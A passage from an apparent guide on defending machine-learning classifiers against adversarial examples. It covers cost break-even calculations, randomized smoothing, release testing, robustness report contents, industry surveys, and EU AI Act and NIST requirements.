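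The calculation also counts only one try per attacker. If each attacker gets five tries, as in the previous section's example, the hardened model stops 24% of attackers instead of 75%.

The break-even share also depends on which ordinary model the team compares with the hardened one. The 99.5% model has a different design from the hardened one, and WideResNet-40-8, a smaller relative of the hardened network, reaches only 95.34%. If the team would otherwise deploy WideResNet-40-8, the break-even share is 2.3%. A team should calculate the share using the model it would otherwise deploy and accuracy figures from its own data.

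### Other controls

A service can use different models for different inputs. For example, if new accounts send 5% of the inputs but 80% of the attacks, the service could use the hardened model only for new accounts.

| Arrangement | Errors on ordinary inputs | Errors on attacked inputs | Cost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model for all | 4,995 | 1,000 | 104,995 |
| Hardened model for all | 63,936 | 247 | 88,636 |
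| Hardened model for new accounts only | 7,898 | 398 | 47,698 |

The split costs about half as much as either single model. Attackers alter 1.6% of the inputs from new accounts and only 0.02% of the rest, and the break-even share lies between these two rates. The split works only while attackers find it hard to look like established customers. If they can buy old accounts cheaply, their inputs will go to the weaker model.

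Limiting what one decision can trigger reduces the cost ratio k. A refund model might approve small claims on its own, while larger ones wait a day or need a second check. If such a limit cuts k from 100 to 5, the break-even share rises from 0.08% to 1.5%, and the service may no longer need a hardened model.

Human reviewers can catch mistakes the model makes on slightly altered inputs, because people still read those inputs correctly. But a service that sends reviewers only the cases where its model has low confidence will miss an adversarial sample that the model labels with high confidence. The service should choose cases by how much damage a mistake would do, and add a random sample. The random sample also helps to estimate q, although if 0.08% of inputs are attacked, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about eight attacked inputs.

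The model can also rely mainly on features the attacker can't change, such as an account's age, as the earlier tests on online payments suggested. The team should check how accurate the model remains with this restriction. Query monitoring and detectors can add further protection, within the limits described earlier.

### Certified defences

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies above. Certified defences avoid this problem because they rest on a proof instead of an attack. One widely used method is randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. It works around an existing classifier:

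1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and answer with the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that a noisy copy gets that label.

If p is above one half, no change with an l2 distance below R can alter the answer:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5.

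The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. The guarantee also has a small chance of being false, often set at 0.1%, because p is estimated from a random sample.

The main drawback is computation. At that 0.1% level, with σ = 0.5, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75, even if the classifier gives all of them the same label. A thousand copies can certify up to 1.23, and 100,000 up to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) note in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that certified defences in general often lower accuracy, add complexity and may need larger models.

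The formula covers l2 changes and gives a much weaker guarantee for l-infinity changes. An attacker who moves each of n numbers by ε makes an l2 change of ε√n. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers l-infinity changes of only up to 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and up to 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step, for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Rotations and crops usually change a picture by far more than the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

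Other certified methods analyse the network itself, using programs called verifiers to produce proofs. These programs also need testing. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues, who found bugs in three established verifiers.

Smoothing suits a service that makes a few thousand valuable decisions a day and needs protection against small l2 changes. It would be hard to run on a platform that handles millions of uploads, because each upload would need a thousand passes through the model.

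### The release test

The team should set the pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit the model. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommend running attack tests automatically in the release pipeline, alongside the ordinary software tests. A workable sequence is:

1. Run a fixed set of stored adversarial samples and known fraud cases. Any sample that the current model handles correctly and the new one doesn't needs an explanation.
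2. Attack the new model afresh, with the checks for a broken attack described earlier, then attack the complete service.
3. Compare clean and robust accuracy with a minimum for each segment that matters, such as a class, a country or a customer group.
4. Confirm that the service's logs record the attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest running the attacks that would harm the organisation most and checking that analysts can trace the logged events back to them.
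5. Release the model to a small share of traffic, with a rollback rule already in force.

The stored samples are quick to run and catch broken preprocessing, but passing them proves little because they are inputs that fooled an earlier model. A new model has different weak points, as Mądry and colleagues' tests with reused samples showed. A useful control is to retrain the old, unhardened model from a new random start. If that copy passes 60% of the stored samples and the hardened model passes 90%, much of the hardened model's score comes from having different weights.

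A team needs enough test inputs in each segment to tell whether the model meets that segment's minimum. Suppose the minimum for pictures of weapons is 60% robust accuracy, and the model gets 63% on 400 pictures. The 95% margin of error is 4.7 points, so the true figure could be as low as 58.3%, and the team can't yet conclude that the model passes. With the same score on 2,000 pictures, the lower limit would be 60.9%, which is above the minimum.

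A rollback rule specifies a measurement, a limit and a person who can act on it. For the hardened model with 6.4% errors on ordinary inputs, reviewers could check 2,000 random decisions in the first week, and the owner could withdraw the model if more than 8% were wrong. If the true error rate were still 6.4%, chance alone would push the result over that limit in roughly one of every 500 such checks. The old model must stay ready to load, with its matching thresholds and preprocessing. Returning to it brings back its weakness to attack, so the rule should also require tighter controls elsewhere, such as sending more cases to reviewers.

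### When to test again

A test result describes one version of a service against the attacks known at the time. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that teams retrain models often and that new attacks keep appearing, so an old evaluation can give a false sense of security. Talluri adds that new attacks have overturned rankings based on a fixed set of older ones. A team can agree in advance which changes require which tests:

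| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Retraining, fine-tuning or a new base model | The whole release test |
| New preprocessing, threshold or review rule | Fresh attacks on the complete service |
| Toolkit or framework upgrade | The same attack on the same model, with old and new versions |
| New attack on a similar model or defence | That attack, then the whole test if it succeeds |
| New country, customer group or input type | Clean and robust accuracy for that segment |
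| Confirmed evasion in service | The same trick and variations on it, added to the stored samples |
| No change for six months | Fresh attacks with current methods |

How often to run scheduled tests is a matter of judgement, and a fraud model may need them more often. They are worthwhile because a model can become easier to attack even when it hasn't changed, for instance when somebody publishes a similar network that attackers can use as a substitute.

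### What a credible report states

Cinà and colleagues identify three recurring problems in robustness tests: measures that don't match, attack code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal amounts of computation. Readers can spot such problems only if the report includes:

- **Threat model:** the attacker's goal and knowledge, the permitted changes, the distance and budget with its scale, and whether the target was the bare model or the complete service.
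- **Toolkit:** its name and exact version or commit, the framework version, and any local changes to the code.
- **Attack settings:** the loss, steps, step size and restarts, and any limit on queries or passes.
- **Sample:** the number of inputs, how the team chose them, and the margin of error.
- **Clean accuracy:** before and after hardening, on the same inputs.
- **Failed attacks:** those that crashed, ran out of queries or found almost nothing, and the results of the controls.

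Failed attacks belong in the report because a broken attack and a robust model produce the same low success rate. Owotogbe and colleagues also want the tool's details in an AI bill of materials, a proposed inventory of the models, data and software in an AI system.

An invented report on an image filter shows how much a few confident sentences can leave out:

> The team hardened the filter by adversarial training and tested it with ART's Auto-PGD at epsilon 8. Attack success fell from 98% to 7% on 200 images. Clean accuracy is 94%. The filter is now secure against adversarial attacks.

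"Epsilon 8" is incomplete without a distance metric and a pixel scale. It is the usual budget for l-infinity with pixel values from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let the attacker replace the whole picture. The report also leaves out whether the attacker wanted a particular label and whether the test included the filter's resizing step.

The missing version number matters because ART 1.14.0 had a fault in this attack. The numbers of steps and restarts are also missing, and there is no evidence that the team made new samples against the hardened model instead of reusing those made on the old one.

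The 7% attack success rate comes from 200 images, so its margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. It is also unclear whether those images included any that the filter had already mislabelled. If the team attacked only correctly labelled images, robust accuracy would be 93% of the filter's 94% clean accuracy, or about 87%. That is 12 points above the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The data are different, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation for such a good result than a record-breaking filter.

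The clean accuracy has no "before" figure. If it was 99% before hardening, errors on ordinary pictures have risen sixfold. The report names one attack and no controls or failures, so its last sentence claims far more than the test could support. A better version, also invented, is only a little longer:

> The test assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and can change each pixel by up to 8/255 to get a banned picture accepted. The team ran the four standard parts of AutoAttack on the hardened filter, including its resizing step, using default settings and 2,000 random banned pictures, and recorded the commit. The filter blocked 94% of the pictures unaltered and 52% under attack (margin of error 2.2 points). Hardening lowered accuracy on 10,000 ordinary pictures from 98.1% to 93.9%. Square Attack, one of the four parts, didn't fool the filter on any pictures that the other three hadn't.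 With no limit on pixel changes, the attack fooled the filter every time. The team did not test rotation or cropping.

The second filter looks worse, but a manager can put its figures into the break-even formula and knows which tests are still missing.

### How firms handle these attacks

Interviews suggest that few firms do any of this. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, a similar share. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

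When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten of the organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong.) Many security analysts also assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health, so others may have been even less prepared.

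Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find the reasons. Nearly half hadn't heard of attacks on machine-learning models. Only one had tested a model for them before release, and none monitored a model for them in service. One participant's company offered its models through a public interface, so an outsider could have attacked them with queries alone, but the participant believed that adversarial samples required access to the company's internal systems.

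Mink and colleagues found that no one was clearly responsible for the task. Data scientists expected security staff, web developers or the company's owner to handle it, and several had never worked with their security team. Some would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough, but a participant who built financial models said the bank would not, because errors cost it money. The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing site and did not try to measure how common each problem was, so their counts don't describe the whole industry.

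There is little newer evidence. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that even practitioners who know the risks struggle to evaluate their own models, and attributes this largely to a lack of university training. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about these attacks, while a machine-learning background had no significant link to concern. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the paper's text contradicts its table on the effect of a privacy background.

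These studies suggest that a release procedure needs a named owner with the authority to delay a launch, since data scientists and security staff may each assume the other group is responsible. None of the studies shows how many firms test their models today.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, providers' instructions for use must also include the accuracy level and the measures used. Paragraph 5 of the 2024 text, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, names adversarial examples and calls for measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, where appropriate.

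The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no attack or toolkit. Paragraph 5 puts what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, so a team that files its attack results only under "robustness" may leave a gap in its documentation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

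Whether the article applies depends on the model's use. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, as well as credit scoring that can deny people a loan. An ordinary photo-labelling service is not on that list.

In December 2026 these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, and its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives the new dates:

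- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery with its own safety rules

Providers that follow an official harmonised standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Until those are finished, a lender can't cite an official test for adversarial samples.

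It can still prepare the evidence. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, calls for documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and for recorded reports of robustness tests. A report with the six items above would provide much of this.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2 E2025) is voluntary US guidance with no application date. It gives developers common terms for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks and for what the attacker knows. It identifies adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient kinds of defence against evasion, but warns that they reduce accuracy or require more computation. It sets no pass mark, so each organisation has to choose and justify its own.
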